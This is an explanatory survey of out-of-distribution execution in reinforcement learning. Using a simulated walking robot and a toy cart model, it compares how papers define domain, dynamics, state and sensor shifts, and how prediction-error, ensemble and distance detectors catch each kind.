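# Out-of-distribution execution in reinforcement learning: how researchers define it and how each kind is detected

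## What it means for a trained agent to run outside its training distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) execution means running a trained reinforcement-learning agent under conditions that its training did not represent. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more numerical reward over time. Engineers often train agents in a simulator and then deploy them in places that only roughly resemble it. Where the match is poor, the agent keeps acting and may act badly. An OOD detector is software that runs alongside the agent and raises an alarm when conditions no longer match those of training.

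### The agent and its environment

Consider a simulated walking robot, *Walker2D*, from Gymnasium, a library of simulated environments for reinforcement learning. The robot has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, and moves in a vertical plane. Every 0.008 seconds the agent receives the state, s, which consists of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and the velocities of the torso and joints. It responds with an action, a, which consists of six torques to apply at the joints. The reward at each step is one point if the robot stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. A run, or episode, ends when the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees), or after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of walking.

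The policy, π(a|s), is the learned rule that picks an action in each state. The transition function, P(s'|s,a), belongs to the environment and gives the probability of each next state s', given the current state and action. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of the problem, consists of the transition function, the sets of states and actions, the reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The walker's 17 numbers do not include the friction of the floor, which is a problem only when friction varies.

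The same chapter treats motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment rather than the agent, because the agent cannot change them at will. A worn knee motor is therefore a change in the environment, just as a wet floor is.

The literature also often uses the visitation distribution, which describes how often a policy reaches each state when it runs in a given environment. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines it as the average d_π = (1/T) Σ d_π^t, where d_π^t is the distribution of states at step t and the sum runs over all T steps. If a trained walker completes 100 full episodes, or 100,000 steps, and leans by more than half a radian in 200 of those steps, the leaning states have a combined weight of 0.002. Other papers use a discounted version that counts pairs of states and actions and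 gives early steps more weight. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) calls this version the "occupancy measure". Both versions depend on the policy and the transition function, so a change in either one is enough to change the distribution.

### Why an unfamiliar run differs from an unfamiliar photograph

Much of the work on OOD detection concerns image classifiers, which can assign high probabilities to their predictions even on inputs unlike their training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. Unlike an agent's actions, however, a classifier's mistakes do not affect which inputs it receives next.

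A policy helps to generate its own future inputs, because each action affects the next state, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) write in *OOD-RL-Bench*. Suppose only the floor has changed, and the walker's right foot slides a little further than it did in training. The torso pitches forward into a posture that was rare in training, the policy outputs poor torques for that posture, and the next posture is even rarer. Within a second, the walker may be in states that never occurred in training.

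Ross and colleagues worked out how fast such errors can grow in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. A policy that errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits would make an expected Tε mistakes in T steps if mistakes did not affect later states. The expected number can instead reach T²ε, because a single mistake may carry the policy to states the expert never demonstrated. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. This is a worst case, but in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T, even if the environment stays the same.

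Sometimes the agent also damages its surroundings. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that drives over a shelf because someone has moved it. Products fall, block the way and damage the agent.

A policy's output does not show when the agent is outside its training distribution. Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an end-to-end learned system returns an action whatever the situation. The walker's neural network turns any 17 numbers into six torques and has no output that means "unfamiliar". The network's confidence can also be misleading. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that policies built from standard ReLU networks, a very common design, make overconfident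 predictions on extreme inputs.

### Three meanings of the phrase

Researchers do not agree on what OOD execution is. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) identifies three usages in earlier work, and the walker can illustrate all three.

In a domain shift, some parameter of the environment, such as friction, gravity or the mass of a limb, has a value that training did not include. A slippery floor is one example. The walker's release history contains a smaller one. Versions 2 to 4 gave the left foot a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, and version 5 set both to 1.9, so the right foot now slides less and takes more force to move. A policy trained on version 4 and run on version 5 therefore faces a domain shift, and none of the 17 inputs measures friction directly.

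In a transition-dynamics shift, P(s'|s,a) differs between training and deployment, so the same action in the same state has a different effect. For example, a robot in a familiar posture may apply a familiar torque but move differently than it did in training because a motor has weakened, a technician has swapped two cables, or the floor is slippery. The definition includes all of these cases because it does not depend on the cause.

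In a state-distribution shift, the robot is in a posture that its data never covered, such as kneeling on one knee after a stumble, though the floor and motors may work exactly as before. This usage comes mainly from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset without further interaction. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, would call this a problem of data coverage, and they class a changed visitation distribution as an effect of a shift rather than a source of one.

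Sensor faults don't fit neatly with these three. In an observation shift, the sensor readings change but the environment behaves as before, as when a joint sensor reads ten degrees too high. A detector with access only to the sensor readings may not be able to distinguish this from a fault in the joint.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector assigns an anomaly score to each step of a run, or to a window of several steps. A higher score means the behaviour is less like training, and the detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) record runs of the trained policy in its training environment and fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They set the threshold using data held back from the fitting. During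 deployment, the score at each step is the prediction error, which is the gap between the predicted next state and the observed one. For example, if the model predicts that a walking robot's torso will be at 1.24 metres and the sensors report 1.10, the error is 0.14 metres. The detector raises an alarm if errors in normal running stay below 0.03.

Other detectors ignore the action and measure how far the current state lies from the training states. Developers usually fit both kinds of detector on normal runs alone. Müller and colleagues explain that normal data are easy to collect, whereas examples of every possible anomaly are difficult and mostly impossible to collect.

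### Two kinds of uncertainty, and ensembles

A large prediction error can occur even when nothing has changed, because the model had too little data or because the outcome is partly random. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data and shrinks as more is collected. If the walking robot has never knelt, a model's prediction of what follows from a kneeling posture is close to a guess, and a thousand kneeling episodes would fix that. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that more data cannot remove. On loose gravel, for example, the same torque from the same posture lands the foot somewhere slightly different each time. A detector that flags this randomness as novelty will repeatedly raise false alarms on the ground where the robot learned to walk.

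Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. According to *JUCAL* (2026), measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible, so a camera aimed at the gravel would make some of those footfalls predictable. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and finds the distinction contradictory as machine-learning researchers now use it. The distinction still works as a rough guide for choosing a detector.

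Researchers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task separately. Haider and colleagues use five models, each with different initial parameters and its own random resample of the data. The models' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and can diverge where data are scarce. Charpentier and colleagues describe the usual calculation for K models that each output a mean prediction μ_k and an estimate of the noise around it. The average of the noise estimates represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the means, (1/K) Σ (μ_k − μ)², where μ is their average, represents epistemic uncertainty. Charpentier and colleagues apply this calculation to predicted reward. Mittag and colleagues use the spread of predicted next states directly as an anomaly score, called ensemble disagreement.

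Suppose three models predict the walker's forward speed one step ahead. In mid-stride they predict 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 metres per second, a variance of about 0.007. From a kneeling posture they predict 0.2, 1.5 and 2.5, a variance of about 0.89. The second variance is more than a hundred times the first, and it can be calculated before the robot moves and without knowing which model is right.

Disagreement depends only on the current state and action, not on the observed outcome, which is also a weakness. If the floor turns slippery in mid-stride, the three models still agree on about 1.0, and all three are wrong. For this reason, Prashant and colleagues call a shift in transition dynamics undetectable by uncertainty estimation. This is a little too strong over a whole run, because the slip may soon put the robot in postures where the models do disagree, but it may already be falling by then.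 Prediction error rises on the first slippery step. Charpentier and colleagues also warn that an ensemble with a finite number of members is not guaranteed to give a meaningful estimate in extreme states, even though ensembles are meant to detect unfamiliar states.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of shifted cases that a detector catches against the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags at each threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the area as the probability that a random positive case, here a shifted one, scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

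Suppose a detector gives four normal steps scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four shifted steps scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. The shifted step scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, the exceptions being 4 and 5 against 6, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Changing the threshold changes the detector's errors but not its AUROC. At a threshold of 4, the detector catches every shifted step but also flags one of the four normal steps, a false-positive rate of 25%. At 7, the false-positive rate falls to zero, but the detector misses half of the shifted steps.

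A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical when it has to catch nearly every shifted step. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares fifteen detectors in six simulated environments. The paper's own detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. It also had the lowest false-positive rate with the threshold set to catch 95% of shifted steps, but that rate was still 12.8%. At the walker's 125 steps a second, this would produce an average of 16 false alarms a second, though they would come in bunches because the detector averages its score over 20 steps.

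Real shifts are rare, which makes the problem worse, and the AUROC does not account for this. If one step in a hundred is shifted, 10,000 steps contain 100 shifted ones, of which the detector catches 95. The other 9,900 produce about 1,270 false alarms, so roughly 7% of all alarms are genuine. Müller and colleagues ask for low false-positive rates partly to spare operators alert fatigue.

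## Deciding which change the detector must catch

A detector compares something it measures in deployment with a record from training. It may measure the state, a sensor reading, the effect of an action, or a parameter such as friction, and a detector that relies on one of these can miss a change that appears only in another. Anyone choosing a detector therefore has to decide what to measure before choosing an algorithm. The published definitions conflict on which changes count. Some exclude faulty sensors, others exclude unfamiliar states, and one includes randomness that was present throughout training.

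### Changed environments and faulty sensors

Researchers first used "out-of-distribution" (OOD) loosely, as two benchmarks from 2021 show. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) applied the term to altered physical parameters in tasks where the agent receives numbers, and to corrupted observations in tasks where it receives images. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) aimed to detect when a process's dynamics differ from those in training. According to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), Danesh and Fern applied the term both to changes in the simulator's physical parameters and to corrupted observations. By that usage, a walking robot with a noisy knee sensor would have "out-of-distribution dynamics" even if the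 physics of its body and floor had not changed.

The name is somewhat justified if "process" means the sequence of readings, since noise changes how one reading follows another. But it is a poor guide for an engineer deciding whether to inspect the floor or the sensor.

Haider and colleagues proposed a narrower definition. Samples from the Markov decision process in which the agent trained are in-distribution, and samples from a perturbed version of that process are OOD if the perturbation is "semantic", meaning that it shifts the transition function. Changed gravity counts as semantic, but sensor noise doesn't, because it hides part of the state from the agent without changing how the environment behaves. Haider and colleagues also consider sensor noise a well-understood problem, since classical detection methods apply directly to most reinforcement-learning systems.

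They don't specify how strong a perturbation must be and treat only the two extremes. If the perturbed environment Γ(M) is almost the same as the original M, any policy should perform about as well as before, and the detector can't be expected to raise an alarm. If the perturbation is severe, the policy should perform worse or behave unexpectedly, and the detector should raise an alarm. They concede that this may be an oversimplification. It assumes that large changes in the dynamics coincide with a loss of performance, which is often but not always true.

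Nasvytis and colleagues object that this scheme has no useful term for sensor faults, although many earlier papers studied them. They call an observation shift a sensory anomaly and a change in the dynamics, P(s'|s,a), a semantic anomaly. "Generalised" OOD detection is the task of detecting either. In their example, a self-driving car trained in normal weather meets a hailstorm, and the ice both corrupts the camera images and makes the road slippery. A definition limited to dynamics would not cover the corrupted images.

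Sensor faults are also worth detecting for a practical reason, since they can sharply reduce a policy's performance. Wibowo and colleagues report results from the benchmark Robust-Gymnasium for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose policy had trained without noise. Without noise, the policy earned an average return, or total reward per episode, of 5,751. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the observations cut this to 901, a loss of 84%. Noise with the same standard deviation on the actions cut it to 3,790, a loss of 34%. Wibowo and colleagues caution that equal standard deviations do not make two disturbances equally strong. Even so, a detector designed to ignore sensor noise would have ignored the disturbance that reduced the return more in these results.

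Both Haider and Nasvytis relate sensor noise to covariate shift, a term from supervised learning that can mislead here. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays constant. For a model that predicts the next state, the input is the current state and action, and the label is the next state. Covariate shift then means that the robot visits unfamiliar states while the dynamics stay the same, which is a state-distribution shift. A faulty sensor can change both p(x) and p(y|x), because the model receives wrong readings before and after each action.

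### Unfamiliar states and noisy ones

None of these definitions covers a walker that is down on one knee while its floor, motors and sensors are all normal. Prashant and colleagues include this case by dividing OOD execution into two kinds. In environment-based OOD execution, the kinds of states and actions are the same as in training, but the transition function is different. In state-based OOD execution, the agent reaches a state that it encountered too rarely in training. Before deployment, developers can search the training data for rarely visited states, but they can't learn from those data how the deployment environment will differ.

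The formal treatment starts with a direct comparison. Write P_train for the transition probabilities that the agent experienced in training, P_deploy for those in deployment and δ for the tolerance. A step under policy π is OOD if

Pr[P_train(s'|s,π(s)) ≠ P_deploy(s'|s,π(s))] > δ.

Nobody knows P_deploy while the robot is running, so in practice a detector estimates how likely the observed transition was under P_train and raises an alarm if that likelihood is low. Prashant and colleagues accept that this covers both altered dynamics and thin data. They still find it insufficient, because it passes a transition whose outcome is highly random but was just as random in training. They replace it with

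Pr[E_train(s'|s,π(s)) ≠ s'] > δ,

where E_train is the average next state in the training experience and s' is the next state in deployment. For discrete states that have no meaningful average, they suggest the most frequent next state instead.

Suppose the walker has crossed a loose board a million times in training, and the board tips left or right with equal probability. The board still tips as it always did, so the direct comparison finds no difference. Under the replacement condition, the outcome differs from the most frequent outcome half the time, so any δ below 0.5 makes the board OOD, however much training data is added. With continuous states and noise, the condition taken literally holds at every step, because a random outcome almost never lands exactly on the average. Prashant and colleagues' detector avoids this problem by thresholding an error instead of testing for exact equality.

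Wibowo and colleagues would not count the board as a shift, because their taxonomy requires a change in the rule that generates the data, however varied the data look. In their example, obstacles move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent's observations differ from step to step, but a shift occurs only if the rule changes, such as when the obstacles start to move at random or two cells at a time. Haider and colleagues would also have to exclude the board, since they treat every sample from the training process as in-distribution, including noise. Even Prashant and colleagues' own abstract excludes it, because it defines a transition as OOD if its probability in deployment differs from that in training, and the board's probabilities have not changed.

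Their reason for including noise is still sensible. In the extreme case they describe, every outcome is equally likely whatever the agent does, so the policy has no influence and the agent should stay away. But this is a warning about a known hazard, and an operator needs to respond to it differently from a warning about something new. A developer who wants both warnings is better off with two alarms than with one definition that merges them. The experiments also do not show whether noise belongs in the definition, because they compare frequent, low-noise states with rare, high-noise ones, so rarity and noise vary together.

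The detection signals are similarly ambiguous. Prashant and colleagues consider a transition that is unlikely under the training model even though the agent's estimate of future reward is confident. The outcome could be naturally random, or the environment could have changed in a way that the reward estimate cannot reflect because it comes from training. Mittag and colleagues add that prediction error can be large even when nothing has changed, for example because the model has too little capacity or the effects of some actions are hard to learn. Their definition is the broadest of all, counting deployment as OOD when any component of the loop between agent and environment diverges from the training set-up.

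The one direct factual dispute is over whether a dynamics model can detect unfamiliar states. Haider and colleagues write that their ensemble represents epistemic uncertainty, while Prashant and colleagues write that probabilistic dynamics models do not capture it. Both can be right, because an ensemble may represent the uncertainty while the anomaly score discards it. Mittag and colleagues' version of the Haider detector draws many sample predictions from the ensemble and uses the smallest error as the score. When the models' predictions differ, the samples spread more widely and one is more likely to fall near the observed state, so greater uncertainty can lower the score.

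### Sources of a shift and its effects

Wibowo and colleagues try to end the confusion by separating what changed from what an observer then sees. They write the probability of everything in a single step, where o is the observation and r the reward, as a product of five factors:

p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s'|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s').

Each factor has its own generating rule, and a shift means that at least one rule has changed. The first factor is a separate source of shift only at the start of an episode, since the previous step produces every later state. For the walker, an initial-state shift might mean starting from a crouch instead of standing. A faulty knee sensor changes the observation rule. Rounding the numbers in the policy's network so that it runs on a cheaper chip causes a policy-implementation shift if the policy's actions change as a result. A slippery floor changes the transition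 dynamics, and a new formula for scoring each step changes the reward rule.

In this scheme, changed trajectories, a lower average reward and a changed visitation distribution are all effects. Wibowo and colleagues see no shift if a policy visits new states only because it has kept learning. Someone protecting a robot may not care whether sparse data or a shift is to blame, because the policy is equally unprepared for a kneeling posture in both cases. The distinction matters much more to someone repairing the robot, who has to decide whether to collect more data or replace a worn motor.

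Changes also differ in timing. A floor may be slippery from the first step of deployment or become slippery halfway through a run. Wibowo and colleagues use "OOD" only for a difference between training and deployment and "non-stationary" only for a change during a run, and they allow for both at once.

Which component a change belongs to depends partly on how the state and action are defined. Random noise that enters after the policy has issued its command counts as a change in transition dynamics, because a stands for the commanded action. A rounding error inside the policy's network counts as a change in policy implementation, though the motor may receive the same wrong torque in both cases. Wibowo and colleagues also treat scenery and road layout that stay fixed for an episode as part of the initial state. By the same reasoning, a slippery floor would be an initial-state shift with unchanged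 dynamics if the walker's state included the floor's friction, and a transition-dynamics shift if it didn't.

Two changes can also mask each other. In another example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability only 0.3, but the camera image is mirrored. The agent sees "left" with probability 0.7 both times, so its first observations don't reveal that two components have changed. Once it moves, the mirrored motion may reveal the camera change. Wibowo and colleagues describe using observed data to identify which component changed as still an open problem.

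### One small system under different changes

A changed parameter acts by changing the transition function, which often changes the visitation distribution. Domain shift and transition-dynamics shift therefore overlap heavily, but neither contains the other. Swapping motor cables changes the dynamics without changing any physical parameter. A domain shift can also leave every transition the policy makes unchanged. For example, one of the parameters that Prashant and colleagues vary is the speed limit of a simulated pendulum, which is 8 in training and anything from 1 to 20 in deployment. If a trained policy never gets near 8, raising the limit to 20 doesn't affect any of its transitions.

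A system with a single number as its state makes it possible to calculate how far the three meanings come apart. Let s be the position of a cart relative to a mark on its track, and let

s' = 0.9s + a + noise,

where the noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 and follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The policy pushes the cart back towards the mark with a = −0.4s. Together these give s' = 0.5s + noise. In the long run the variance v of the state must satisfy v = 0.25v + 0.01, so v is 0.0133 and the standard deviation is 0.115. A dynamics model with the right coefficients predicts 0.5s, and its error is just the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.100.

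Suppose the developers also fit an ensemble, with each member estimating the coefficient 0.5 from its own 100 transitions. The estimates will differ between members by about 0.1/(0.115 × √100), or 0.087. The members' predictions will therefore differ by about 0.087 times the distance from the mark, or about 0.01 at a typical position.

Suppose someone pushes the cart to s = 2 and lets go. The cart is now 17 standard deviations from the mark, far outside the training data. It returns quickly, on average to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 over the next three steps, which leaves it about two standard deviations out. A detector that measures distance from the training states raises an alarm at once, and ensemble disagreement rises to 0.17, seventeen times its usual value. But the dynamics have not changed, and the correct model's errors on the way back are as small as usual. Mittag and colleagues describe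 this case, where the agent is in unfamiliar states but every transition remains predictable, as a gap that transition models cannot cover. The push produces a single error of about 2 if the detector is running at the time, but a run that begins at s = 2 doesn't include that error.

In the opposite case, the cart is back at the mark and the coefficient changes from 0.9 to −0.1. The combined rule becomes s' = −0.5s + noise, so the cart now tends to jump to the other side of the mark at each step. The variance depends on the square of the combined coefficient, which is still 0.25, so the state and the action each have exactly the same distribution as before. A detector that examines one state at a time will miss the change, however long it runs. The ensemble receives the same mix of inputs as in training, and its members agree as closely as they did then.

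The prediction error does grow, because the model still predicts 0.5s while the cart now moves to −0.5s on average. The error becomes −s plus noise, and its standard deviation rises from 0.100 to √(0.0133 + 0.01), or 0.153. Mittag and colleagues recommend prediction error for cases like this, where the dynamics change but individual states remain plausible. The signal is weak at any single step, though. With an alarm threshold at an error of 0.3, the false-positive rate is about 0.3%, and the detector flags only 5% of the steps after the change. The single-step AUROC is 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Pooling many steps would help, and so would comparing successive states, whose correlation has flipped from +0.5 to −0.5. The detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose computes such correlations over a window of recent states.

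The reversed coefficient is also awkward for Haider and colleagues' definition, because the perturbation is severe by its first criterion but minor by its second. The transition function has changed drastically, but any reward that depends only on the current state and action has the same average as before, so the policy loses nothing. An alarm is a nuisance if the operator cares only about reward, but if a broken part caused the change and may get worse, the operator would probably want to hear about it early.

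A constant force of 0.5, such as a steady wind, affects both kinds of signal. From the first step on, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 on average, five times the standard deviation of the noise. Meanwhile, the cart drifts to an average position of 0.5, then 0.75, and finally 1.0, almost nine standard deviations from the mark. The ensemble does not detect the force on the first step, when the cart is still in a familiar position. Once the cart reaches 1.0, the ensemble's disagreement is about nine times its usual value.

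The reversed coefficient is a special case, because most changes to the dynamics also change which states the system visits. If the coefficient rises from 0.9 to 1.2, the combined rule becomes s' = 0.8s + noise. The standard deviation of the prediction error grows by 12%, to 0.112, while the standard deviation of the state grows by 44%, to 0.167, because deviations in the state carry over from one step to the next. Although only the dynamics have changed, the change is easier to see in the states than in the prediction errors. If the coefficient falls to 0.7, the prediction error hardly changes, at 0.102, and the states move closer to the mark, so a detector based on distance would rate the run as slightly more normal than training.

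This may help to explain how *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) can detect anomalies well with only two statistics, a result that otherwise seems to make the definitions irrelevant. The statistics are the mean over an episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. The detector matches or surpasses current ones on standard tests with about one six-hundredth of the computation. The researchers conclude that diverse anomalies often change the same few simple statistics. The constant force fits that description well, but the reversed coefficient does not, because it leaves the mean position at zero.

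Suppose a faulty sensor on the cart reads 0.5 too high, so the policy acts on the reading o = s + 0.5. The reading jumps by 0.5 when the fault begins. After that, the readings follow the rule o' = 0.5o + 0.05 + noise, the same rule they would follow if the sensor were sound and a real force of 0.05 were pushing the cart. The readings average 0.1 in both cases, but the cart's actual position averages 0.1 with the real force and −0.4 with the faulty sensor. A detector that starts after the fault cannot distinguish the two cases from readings and actions, however good its model. It needs a second sensor or some other independent check on the cart's position.

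### Choosing the comparison

Before choosing a signal, a developer has to decide which distribution the agent should stay within. Hodge and colleagues distinguish what a trained model has learned from its operational design domain, the conditions in which developers have to show that the system is safe. For a car intended for Europe, a rare European traffic sign with few training images is inside the domain but outside what the model has learned, while a Chinese sign is outside both. Both signs are OOD relative to the model, but an alarm over the European sign means that the developers should add training data, while an alarm over the Chinese sign means that the car is operating outside its intended conditions.

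It also helps to know which changes harm the policy in question. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, to reach a goal on a grid and then changed one component at a time. Shifting the agent's view by one cell sharply reduced success for DQN and A2C but only slightly for PPO. Making the obstacles move did the most damage to PPO, while DQN recovered from it better than from any other change. The agents kept learning after each change, so the results do not apply directly to a policy that stays fixed in deployment. They do suggest that developers cannot rank the dangers from a list of possible faults alone. A developer with a simulator can introduce each plausible fault, measure how much it reduces the policy's performance, and then look for a signal that responds to the most harmful faults.

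| Definition | What it compares | Signal that moves | Signal that cannot register the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain shift | Parameter values in deployment with those in training | Prediction error, if the parameter affects transitions that the policy makes | Ensemble disagreement, while states and actions stay familiar |
| Transition-dynamics shift ("semantic" for Haider and Nasvytis) | The transition function in deployment with the one in training | Prediction error, and often the states as well | Distance of single states from the training states, if the visitation distribution stays the same; ensemble disagreement, under the same condition |
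| State-distribution shift ("state-based" for Prashant, where data are thin) | The current state with the states in the training data | Distance from the training states; ensemble disagreement | Prediction error, if the model is still accurate there |
| Observation shift ("sensory" for Nasvytis) | The reading for a given state with the reading for the same state in training | Prediction error and distance, both calculated from readings | Readings and actions alone cannot separate a constant sensor offset from a constant force |
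| Mismatch with the expected outcome (Prashant's replacement condition) | The observed next state with the average next state in training | Prediction error, including the part due to ordinary noise | Ensemble disagreement, where noise is the only cause and data are plentiful |
| Change in any generating rule (Wibowo) | The joint distribution of a whole step before and after the change | Depends on which of the five components changed | The distribution of observations alone, if two changes cancel out |

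## Detecting unfamiliar states when the environment has not changed

The kneeling walker's floor, motors and sensors are all normal. Its problem is poor dataset coverage, which means that the training data contain few or no states like the current one. Coverage matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm cannot collect more data. The 2020 tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of medical treatment, where the data record physicians' decisions for real patients, and it would be unacceptable to let a partly trained policy experiment on patients to fill the gaps.

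### Why a policy leaves its dataset

The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, π_β. A learned policy that copied it perfectly would visit the same states equally often, but it would earn no more reward. To earn more, it has to act differently in some states, so the tutorial describes offline learning as answering "what if" questions about actions that nobody recorded. Acting differently creates one mismatch during training and another during deployment, and the literature often treats them as the same problem.

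The training mismatch concerns actions. Many algorithms learn a Q-function, Q(s,a), which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They fit Q(s,a) to the target

r + γ Q(s',a'),

where γ is the discount factor. The reward r and next state s' come from the dataset, but a' is the action that the current policy would take in s'. If the data contain no such action in that state, Q(s',a') is a guess that no record can correct.

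These guesses tend to be too high, because the policy favours the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are all worth 10, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 13.1. An agent that could interact with the environment would try the action, receive 10 and correct the estimate. An offline agent cannot make this correction, so the overestimate enters the training target for the preceding state and makes that state's estimated value too high as well.

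The mismatch at deployment concerns states. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) write in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training the Q-function involves no state-distribution shift, because the update never needs a value for a state outside the data, but that the policy may encounter such a shift at test time. Prashant and colleagues cite this paper for the definition of OOD execution as a changed state distribution. The remark about test time supports the citation, but the paper's method addresses unfamiliar actions.

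Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that the policy favours more than the data do. It adds the following penalty to the usual fitting error, with a weight α:

α (E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_πβ[Q(s,a)]).

The first average is over the learned policy's actions and the second is over the recorded ones, both in states from the dataset. If the Q-function is a table, setting the derivative to zero gives a new value of the usual target minus α(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1). With α = 1, an action that the policy picks 60% of the time but that was recorded 10% of the time has its value lowered by 5. If the policy picks an action 10% of the time and it was recorded 50% of the time, its value rises by 0.8. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the adjustment is never positive. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher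 than its true value.

That guarantee covers only states in the dataset. CQL's value for the kneeling walker can be too high or too low, so it can't be used to tell whether the state is unfamiliar or safe. CQL can still make unfamiliar states less common, because a policy whose actions resemble those in the dataset will usually stay near the recorded states.

### How small mistakes accumulate

A policy that makes few mistakes in familiar states can still reach unfamiliar ones. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a bound for imitation learning that allows a policy with error rate ε up to εT² mistakes in T steps, instead of εT. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation, which assumes that the policy gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The first mistake occurs at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and leads to T−t+1 mistakes in total. Multiplying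 these two quantities and summing over t gives the expected number of mistakes.

For a full walker episode of 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, the sum is 368 mistakes, although εT is 1. With ε = 0.0001, the sum is still 48 mistakes, although εT is 0.1. The bound εT² gives 1,000 and 100 for these cases, which is two to three times too high but on the right scale. The tutorial treats imitation as a favourable case because the data include the best action for every recorded state. Offline reinforcement learning instead has to infer good actions from rewards.

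Many systems can recover from a mistake, so the total extra cost can be much smaller. Ross and colleagues show that if a single mistake adds at most u to the cost the expert would then incur, the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost over the walker's episode is at most 5, instead of 368. However, ε must now be the error rate on the states that the learned policy itself visits. Their algorithm, DAgger, lowers this rate by running the policy and asking the expert what it should have done in each state. Offline learning rules out both steps. Even when an expert is available, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that such queries do not improve on plain imitation in the worst case.

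In this analysis, the first mistake happens in a familiar state, so a detector of unfamiliar states can flag only the states that follow the mistake. If the walker takes half a second to fall, the detector has about 60 steps to raise an alarm.

### Distance from the training data

The nearest-neighbour detector, one of the simplest, finds the k training states closest to the current one and uses the distance to them as its anomaly score. The 17 numbers in the walker's state have different units, so the developer first divides each by its standard deviation in the data. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 metres for the torso's height and 0.1 radians for its tilt. A state that differs from its nearest neighbour by 0.2 metres in height and 0.2 radians in tilt is then four standard deviations away in height and two in tilt, a combined distance of about 4.5. Without the scaling, the two differences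 would count equally.

A density detector instead estimates how concentrated the training states are around the current one and raises an alarm where the estimate is low. However, an unfamiliar state can also have high density, especially when it has many components. If 17 scaled readings are independent and normally distributed, density is highest where they all equal their averages. It is almost 5,000 times the density at a typical distance from that point, yet practically no real state lies near it. A robot whose readings had all frozen at their averages would therefore receive the best possible score. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, point to a related failure in two kinds of neural density model, normalising flows and variational autoencoders, which often assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution samples than to normal ones.

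The opposite error can happen at the start of an episode. Suppose the walker normally moves at 4 metres a second with a standard deviation of 0.5, but is almost at rest for the first 1% of its steps. A detector that fits a single bell curve to all recorded speeds will place the resting walker about six standard deviations from the mean, so it will raise an alarm at the start of every run, although every training run started in the same way. If the developer has set the threshold to flag 1% of normal steps, these harmless starts may account for all of them.

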